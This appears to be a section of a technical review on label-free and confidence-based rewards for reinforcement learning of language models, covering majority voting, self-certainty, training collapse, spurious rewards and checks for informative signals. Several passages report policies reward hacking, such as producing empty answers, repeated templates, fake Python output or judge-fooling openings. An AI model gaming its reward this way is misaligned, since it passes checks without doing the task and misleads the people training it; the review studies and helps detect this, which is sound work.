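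Confidence is also unreliable for ranking rollouts. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 attempts at each task in a benchmark for AI agents and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. For four of five models, this did worse than picking at random. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 18.0% instead of 25.9%. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, the same rule raised three models' scores by one to two points and slightly lowered the scores of the other two.

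They suggest one reason is that the digits in a calculation are often highly predictable even when the model is unsure of the step as a whole. They got better results from looking at where the uncertain stretches fell. In correct attempts, the model tended to be uncertain early and less so later, and choosing attempts by this pattern beat choosing at random in every test. They used this only to choose among finished attempts, not to train a model.

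### Voting on answers

TTRL, a 2025 method by Zuo and colleagues, uses majority voting. It samples several rollouts for a prompt, extracts their final answers, and gives a reward of 1 to every rollout with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. EMPO, by Qingyang Zhang and colleagues, groups equivalent answers into clusters and rewards each rollout with its cluster's share of the group. If eight rollouts to the circle problem give 33 four times, 35 three times and 31 once, the rewards and GRPO advantages are:

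| Answer | Rollouts | Majority reward | Cluster reward | Majority advantage | Cluster advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.500 | +1 | +0.77 |
| 35 | 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.26 |
| 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1 | −2.32 |

Clustering is denser in that it grades the losing answers, and it hardly penalizes a close second. Both methods score only whole outputs, so every token in a rollout gets the same credit.

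Voting needs answers that software can compare. For mathematics, matching numbers or normalized strings is enough. Clustering free text by meaning usually takes an entailment model, which reintroduces a second model, and for essays it is hard to say what a vote would count. Programs are also hard to compare, since two that look different may do the same thing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves out voting for that reason.

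### How sharpening works

The effect of voting on a single prompt is easy to calculate. He and colleagues consider an update that maximizes the vote reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal result of that update is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose this factor is 2. On one prompt, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

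| Updates | Prompt 1: right answer | Prompt 2: right answer | Prompt 2: leading wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 80% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 89% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 97% |

The same rule pushes the model toward always answering the first prompt correctly and never answering the second correctly, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

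He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least some minimum progress. The convergence is geometric. With ideal updates, the total probability of the other answers is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each update, which is one half in the table. In the limit, the policy produces only outputs that end in the initial majority answer, and their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.

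A stable majority is a reasonable assumption with many rollouts but not with few. If a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a vote among eight rollouts picks the less likely one 17% of the time and ties another 23%. The theorem also measures drift from the current policy, which changes during training. A penalty for drifting from the fixed starting model would stop the process early, and the first prompt in the example would stay at 75%. But the penalties people use are far too weak for this. With a coefficient of 0.005, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ before the penalty balanced the reward.

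He and colleagues checked the prediction on four math problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per step. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability and had about 99% after 50 steps, so an answer can take over without a majority if it has more votes than any other.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, again one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. For 22 problems, training did not change whether the model's most likely answer was correct. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

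### Early gains and later collapse

The first results were encouraging. TTRL trains on the test problems themselves without seeing their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%, with the majority vote of 64 samples counted as the model's answer.

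*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also trained a model without a set of prompts. The model wrote questions on a given topic and answered each one several times. Answers earned a reward if they matched the majority, and questions earned one if their answers neither all agreed nor all differed. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. However, a reward for using the right format alone raised the scores to 82.6% and 55.3%, so about 70% of the gain on linear equations did not require voting.

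However, longer training can reduce accuracy. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. When rewarded for matching the majority vote, the model at first matched or beat the same model trained on the true answers. Later, its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five different rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

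The five rewards were majority voting and the four confidence scores defined above. They failed in three ways, each of which can be explained by the formula.

Training on sequence probability made the outputs very short, because each additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. A 50-token answer with a probability of 0.98 per token gets a reward of 0.36, while a 500-token solution with 0.99 per token gets 0.007. The model is more confident in each token of the longer solution, but the reward is 55 times smaller.

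Training on token entropy or average log-probability led to repetition. Dividing log-probability by length removes the penalty for long outputs, but padding an answer with a predictable loop then raises the average. Cross-model entropy has the same weakness.

Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass over the data. Majority voting ignores individual tokens, so it does not directly reward brevity or repetition. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is gentler because it only pushes each distribution away from uniform. The four-token example is consistent with this, since a policy can score well while two tokens still have substantial probability.

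Voting has its own loophole, because an answer unrelated to the question earns full reward if every rollout gives it. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with the cluster reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 71.8% to 0% between steps 120 and 140. The outputs became longer and more random, but they converged on one dominant final answer.

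In the same study, training on self-certainty collapsed in the opposite way. Outputs shrank from about 990 tokens to 100-token templates, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 within 60 steps, and GSM8K accuracy again reached zero. The collapse was abrupt, and the starting model probably explains much of the difference from He and colleagues' result. When Joarder and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model He and colleagues used, it still had 81% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 200. Accuracy fell to zero for all three Qwen2.5 models, which had up to 7 billion parameters.

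Joarder and colleagues then combined the two rewards, normalizing each one within the group before averaging them. This delayed the collapse to around step 250 but did not prevent it, because a policy that always writes the same template with the same answer satisfies both rewards. Adding a penalty on the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy kept training stable. These are typically tokens that are already likely and also receive a high advantage, and the penalty limits how far one update can change their probabilities. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still had 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340, and the 3-billion-parameter model had 95%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues claim only resistance to collapse.

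### Confidence rewards for code

Code would be a useful application, since many programming tasks have no tests. In June 2026, Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared unit tests with self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. These are accuracies on LiveCodeBench:

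| Reward | Peak, 16 rollouts | End, 16 rollouts | End, 8 rollouts | End, 16 rollouts with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Average log-probability | 15.1% | 13.9% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0% | 13.3% | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| Unit tests | – | 15.4% | 15.6% | – |

Neither a KL penalty nor more rollouts prevented the collapse. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005, kept entropy somewhat higher, but outputs still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 1,000 and 1,500. With the penalty, final results were slightly better for two of the rewards and worse for token entropy. The apparent benefit for self-certainty is uncertain because that run ended at step 80, while the run without a penalty continued to step 200. The self-certainty runs with fewer rollouts also stopped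 by step 80, so they may have scored higher only because they had less time to get worse.

The collapse sometimes shortened outputs and sometimes lengthened them. At step 100 of the main comparison, all four confidence rewards had cut outputs to roughly 700 to 1,000 tokens. In the runs with 16 rollouts that continued to step 150 or beyond, every reward except self-certainty ended with outputs near the 8,192-token limit and almost no entropy. Averaged confidence can be high in both cases, since a short template and an endless loop are equally predictable.

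After self-certainty training, the model was more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and the gap in confidence between them had narrowed, so the reward became less informative as training went on. Switching to unit tests let the model recover only if the switch came early. After 40 steps with tests, a model first trained on self-certainty for 50 steps reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on tests from the start, while one first trained on self-certainty for 105 steps reached only 12.0%.

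Qwen3-4B is the one exception. Trained with self-certainty, it reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, against 34.6% with unit tests, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. The two methods tied on a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, and unit tests were slightly ahead on competition math. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence rewards can work for more capable models. But their 7-billion-parameter coding model did collapse, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

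### Small datasets and test-time training

The number of training problems also affects whether a model collapses. He and colleagues trained with majority voting on 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps in each run. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more showed reward hacking. The difference between 32 and 512 problems held for all three random seeds.

They believe that a small dataset changes the model's behavior only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer changes the model. With 32 problems, this soon happens to the whole dataset, while a large dataset still has problems on which the rollouts disagree.

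This makes test-time training, where a model trains on the problems it has to solve, one of the safer uses of voting. On 40 competition problems, He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and stayed up, and accuracy on a different competition also improved. Confidence rewards on code did not produce the same result. When Jin and colleagues trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the model collapsed later than it did with the full training set, but training on self-certainty still lowered accuracy on those same problems from 16% to 10%.

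Training on majority votes can improve a model even when the votes are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answers were still all wrong, yet accuracy on two separate competitions had improved. The model was learning something other than the answers to these problems, possibly a more consistent way of working and presenting results. For Qwen models, even random rewards can bring gains.

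### Collapse as a forecast

The timing of collapse could indicate how well a model would respond to ordinary RLVR, if collapse comes sooner when the model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness. He et al. define the model collapse step as the training step at which the majority-vote reward's accuracy against the true reward falls below 1%. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later improved more on a math competition after one pass of training with true answers. The collapse step predicted this improvement better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one.

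The test used settings chosen to speed up the collapse and took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs. He et al. also say that the test needs no true answers, but this seems to conflict with their definition, which compares the vote reward with the true reward. A sudden change in entropy or output length might work as a substitute, but someone would have to check that it gives the same ranking.

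The evidence is also weaker than seven evenly spread results would provide. In the fast version, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two clusters. The test looks promising for rejecting clearly unsuitable models, but it is less clear that it can choose between two good ones.

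### The case for sharpening

Defenders of these methods can argue that sharpening is useful even if it adds no knowledge. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time already has the ability to solve it, but someone who asks once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this view, in which self-improvement makes good answers easier to sample, a computational gain rather than a statistical one.

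Sharpening can also happen when a model is used, without training. In one set of results from *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), a model scored 29.2% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling and 54.2% with a majority vote. The paper's own sampling method raised the model's score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, from 20.7% to 51.8%. The model could therefore already solve many of the problems it missed with ordinary sampling. Training on votes requires the extra samples only during training instead of at every use, but it puts the model at risk of collapse.

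The possible gain depends on how often the majority answer is right. If half of all prompts resemble prompt 1 in the earlier table and half resemble prompt 2, full sharpening raises average accuracy from 45% to 50%. But on prompts like prompt 2, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts falls from 97% to zero, which hurts anyone who can check several attempts and keep the best. If each prompt changed independently, full sharpening could never raise average accuracy above the share of prompts whose majority answer was right at the start.

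TTRL did exceed that limit on MATH-500, so training on some prompts must have helped with others. All prompts in a batch update the same parameters, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that in a batch of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects its own prompt. In their first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer, and the update based on votes still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

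Wrong rewards, then, do harm only if their errors point in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of majority voting were specific to each prompt and largely canceled out on all five models they examined. The expected update had the same direction, within measurement error, as one based on true answers. Flipping 20% of the true rewards at random did not change the direction either. But when they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the cosine with the true-reward update fell to 0.29. Self-certainty also makes shared errors, because it favors the same style of answer on every prompt. Its cosine was 0.90 on a small Qwen model and, even with the effect of length removed, only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

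However, similar updates did not produce equally good models. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues measured these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain with one sample | Gain with a majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on voted answers delivered 90% of the improvement that true answers did in accuracy on a single try, but only about a quarter of the improvement in the answer the model gives most often over many tries. The first result supports the claim that sharpening makes existing ability reliable, and the second shows what true answers add. The runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed after 1,000. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

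They recommend fresh, varied prompts, because repeating the same ones could let errors build up. He et al. found repetition safer, since their stable runs repeated a few dozen problems hundreds of times. The two recommendations may apply to different lengths of training, but neither study tested that.

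## Testing whether a signal is informative

Majority voting makes errors that mostly cancel across prompts, while self-certainty favors the same style of answer on every prompt. A small calculation shows why this difference between noise and bias matters for any training signal. Suppose two rollouts for a prompt differ in true quality by 0.02, and a score adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each. The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}=0.071$, so the score puts the better rollout first with probability

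$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.071}\right)=0.61,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose the score also favors the worse rollout by 0.03, perhaps because it is longer. The average difference becomes −0.01, and the chance of a correct ranking drops to 44%.

Scoring each rollout several times and averaging helps in one case and hurts in the other:

| Scores averaged per rollout | Correct rankings, noise only | Correct rankings, noise and bias |
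|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 44% |
| 4 | 71% | 39% |
| 25 | 92% | 24% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 8% |

Averaging repeated measurements of a signal removes the noise but leaves the bias, so if the bias ranks responses wrongly, averaging makes the wrong ranking more certain. Cosine similarity is deterministic, so repeating the measurement changes nothing, but training over thousands of prompts has a similar averaging effect.

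### Random errors and exploitable ones

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how checking errors affect training by adding them to a reliable checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With random errors at a rate of 20% or 50%, the models learned more slowly but mostly reached about the same accuracy as without them. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and then learned normally.

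Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, nearly every rollout earned the reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that accuracy with the "python" checker ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the correct checker. When the required word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy ended at 64.3%. A model can put "Certainly!" in front of a sound solution, whereas writing code it can't run interferes with the arithmetic.

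The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, training collapsed when the checker accepted near misses on just one side of the true answer, but only plateaued when it accepted them on both sides, even though its error rate was then strictly higher.

For random errors, the rates are more useful. If a pass/fail checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for an incorrect one by

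$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

$J$ equals $2\,\text{AUC}-1$. Theory predicts that learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards ($J=0.2$), compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee that a particular model will learn.

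### Reward variance and the speed of learning

A score can rank every pair correctly and still teach slowly if it hardly separates the outputs that the policy is likely to write. Training raises the average reward by moving probability from worse outputs to better ones, and moving it gains little when they all earn about the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the separation by the reward variance,

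$$V(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $\bar V^{-1/3}$, where $\bar V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher. The limit also applies to raising true quality.

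In their experiments, a strong reward model stood in for human judgment as the "true" reward. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on that reward, on learned approximations of it, and on a version that kept every ranking but compressed the differences. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured these properties on the policy's own outputs:

| Reward | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
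|---|---|---|
| Approximation trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Approximation trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised true quality more slowly than training on less accurate approximations. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one approximation worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the rise in true quality was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few rewards.

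A reward with high variance must also be accurate. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy that Razin and colleagues tried. Training against it raised its score the most, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that separates one model's outputs well may barely separate another's.

Most of these experiments used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which removes some of the slowness but also magnifies noise.

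### Checks before training

The easiest check is to measure how much scores vary within a prompt. A developer can sample eight rollouts for each of 100 prompts and compare the spread of the rollouts' scores with the spread among paraphrases of a single rollout. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.011 among rollouts and 0.010 among paraphrases. The variances are then 0.000121 and 0.000100, so at most about 17% of the variation between rollouts reflects anything other than wording, and even that part might come from differences in length or format.

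The test outputs have to come from the policy that will be trained. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the approximation trained on other models' outputs correctly ranked 76% of pairs from a public dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. Training on rewards with this pattern worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

The next check is the AUC, which needs people to label some outputs as correct or incorrect. For essays they can pick the better of two outputs, and the share of pairs on which the score agrees with them serves the same purpose. Small samples can mislead. With $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect outputs, the AUC of a useless score has a standard error of about

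$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

With 50 of each, an uninformative score will have an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. With 500 of each, the range is 0.46 to 0.54. Comparing only rollouts for the same prompt, as GRPO does, leaves fewer pairs, so it requires a larger sample. The AUC of length alone is a useful baseline, because a score that does no better may mostly be measuring length.

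Nguyen and colleagues describe the AUC as a necessary but not sufficient check. The AUC was at chance in their failed mathematics runs and above 0.8 in their successful biology runs. But in distillation experiments by Li, Zuo and colleagues, a teacher that failed had a slightly higher AUC than one that succeeded.

An AUC computed on ordinary outputs also leaves out the unusual ones that training will favor. A developer can look for those by sampling many outputs per prompt and having someone read the highest-scoring one for each. If one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a top score, 64 samples for a single prompt will include it only 6% of the time. Over 100 prompts, about six of the 6,400 outputs will contain it, and they should be the highest-scoring ones for their prompts.

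Some tricks are too rare at first to show up this way, so it makes sense to write a few by hand, such as an empty answer, a copy of the prompt, or one good sentence repeated ten times. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy trained against a language-model judge that generic openings could fool. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly to empty answers. A score that passes these tests may still fail during training. One reward model for reasoning steps withstood a direct attack, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it.

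### Controls that remove the information

Training can improve a model for reasons unrelated to what the signal measures. Control runs keep the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps but take some of the information out of the reward:

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the scores among rollouts for the same prompt | Which rollout earned which score | The size and spread of the scores |
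| Reward each rollout by a coin flip | All information about the output | The effects of the algorithm and the prompts |
| Use the reference answer to a different prompt | Information specific to the prompt | The references' usual style, length and layout |
| Reward only the right format | Any judgment of content | The incentive to follow the format |

Shuffling is a stricter comparison than coin flips because it leaves the set of advantages GRPO receives for each prompt unchanged. A mismatched reference tests whether the policy learned the references' content or only their form. Self-distillation kept most of its gain in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments when the references were solutions to other problems. Feature matching and cross-model entropy kept part of theirs when the networks had random weights.

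### Why random rewards helped some models

The best-known result of this kind comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math problems, starting from 49.4% on MATH-500, and changed only the reward:

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
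| Agreement with a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Having an answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and OLMo models, the same random and incorrect rewards mostly had little effect or lowered accuracy. Even for Qwen, the gain was much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data cutoff. On that test, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

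Part of the gain comes from the model writing code more often, which it could already do before training. Untrained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. Those solutions were right 61% of the time, far more often than those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. Forcing each solution to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

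Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can favor one habit over another because of clipping, the part of GRPO's objective that limits how far one update can usefully raise a token's probability. A typical limit is 20% of the current value, which lets a token go from 0.50 to 0.60 but only from 0.010 to 0.012. This favors what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, they did not get the same gain within 650 steps, although those runs rose or fell unpredictably depending on the seed.

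Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is not conclusive, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards while a small bias can accumulate. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model distilled from a reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable.

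Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because fewer of their rollouts are wrong, so fewer coin-flip rewards go to mistakes. When $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, their formula for the expected loss of credit to correct answers is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. But this equals all the credit that correct answers would have received from true rewards. The loss is also the same whether 2 or 14 of 16 rollouts are correct. The argument can explain why training is steadier for a strong model, but it is harder to see how it explains an improvement.

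Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a benchmark released later, both rates were zero. When they trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the similar idea that training on spurious rewards shifts the model toward retrieving stored answers.

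Memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues reported such gains on synthetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of main pre-training and one from shortly afterward, when training had moved to a more selective mix of data. They trained both checkpoints on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The difference must come from the model being trained, since nothing else in each comparison changed.

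The prompt matters too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

These best runs are far above the averages. In the first comparison, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the mean gain was 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires correct answers, so a developer without labels could not count on such a result. Because runs vary this much, a single lucky one can also make a useless reward look excellent.

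Nobody has settled which mechanism matters most, and several may operate together. The gain from random rewards is still a useful baseline for testing a new signal. Majority voting gained 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than the 21.4 gained with random rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that majority voting in TTRL often failed to help models outside the Qwen family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and routinely including a meaningless reward as a control.

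### Gradient tests and matched compute

A full set of control runs takes a lot of compute. A gradient test takes less because it needs only to compute the update a signal would make on a fixed batch and compare its direction with an estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues applied such a test to a dense reward and then checked whether the training results matched.

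This reward credits each part of a solution with the change it makes in the estimated chance of success, as do the two methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried. The method splits each solution into six segments and samples four continuations at each of the five cuts. If two of the four continuations sampled just before a segment succeed, and three of the four sampled just after it do, the segment gets +0.25.

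The gradient test used only the part of the update that GRPO could not produce by reweighting whole solutions, since that is what dense credit adds. That part had a cosine of 0.84 with the reference direction. Shuffling the credits among the parts of each solution, as a control, reduced the cosine to −0.01, so the reward was clearly informative by this test.

In training, the result depended on whether the comparison held updates, generated tokens or training time equal. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was 1.5 points more accurate with the dense reward than with plain GRPO, but after the same number of generated tokens it was 14.3 points less accurate. The continuations used 91% of the tokens, so the dense reward got 50 updates while plain GRPO got 584. With equal training time, the gap was only 7.8 points, because a GPU can generate many continuations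 at once and never has to train on them. Using one continuation per cut reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time.

A verifier marked every continuation right or wrong, so the study tests whether denser credit is worth the extra compute, not directly whether a signal can replace a verifier. Generating twenty extra continuations per solution also takes far more compute than a likelihood or embedding score, which needs only one forward pass over the rollout.

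The study's closest comparison is a small predictor that estimates the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. It generated no extra tokens but added 23% to 24% to training time. At equal tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind plain GRPO and the other 0.7 points ahead. At equal training time, the predictor left room for fewer updates, and both versions finished behind, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

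The gradient test ranked the versions with one, two and four continuations correctly once Singh and colleagues divided by the number of tokens. But it overestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points for every reward they checked, an error as large as the gains they hoped to detect. The test describes one step from the starting model, but the model changes over the many steps of training. The test also needs correct answers to estimate the reference direction, so a project without a verifier could run it only on a labeled sample.

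The baseline needs as much care as the new signal. Selecting prompts of medium difficulty raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points in the same study, but doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO worked just as well. When references are available, SFT with the same number of steps is often the most important baseline, as it was for the BLEU reward.

### Signs of trouble during training

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a reward that rises while quality on held-out prompts stays flat or falls. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems with a deliberate loophole. The training reward climbed to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, but the reward measured without the loophole peaked at 0.51, dropped to 0.19 after one pass over the data, and reached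 zero after two.

The measure of held-out quality must come from something other than the reward, such as a small set of labeled problems or blind comparisons by people. On 200 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small decline can be due to chance. Using the same problems each time makes changes easier to detect. The checks must also be frequent, since checking every 100 steps would have missed the start of the hacking in Deng's experiment.

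Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. In one study of self-generated rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for 0.7%, while single-try accuracy stayed flat or rose. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting results for each problem, along with the chance of solving a problem at least once in several tries.

A score can also lose its validity as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's incorrect answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Periodically repeating the AUC check on fresh rollouts would reveal such a decline.

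Output length, the share of repeated phrases, entropy and the KL divergence from the starting model need no labels and are easy to record at every step. However, neither a rise nor a fall in any of them reliably shows that training is going well. Confidence rewards usually drove entropy toward zero, sometimes with very short outputs and sometimes with very long ones. When Singh and colleagues gave their dense reward too much weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58. The KL divergence was about 30 times that of runs with a low weight, but output length barely changed, and the gradient test still gave a cosine of at least 0.97. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve in some runs with rising entropy and in others with falling entropy.

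A sudden change in any of these measurements is a reason to stop and read some outputs. Deng and colleagues propose another indicator, the main direction in which training moves the parameters. Between steps 20 and 80, its average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacked one. But by step 80 the reward had been near its maximum for about 30 steps, so this comparison would have confirmed the hacking too late to prevent it.
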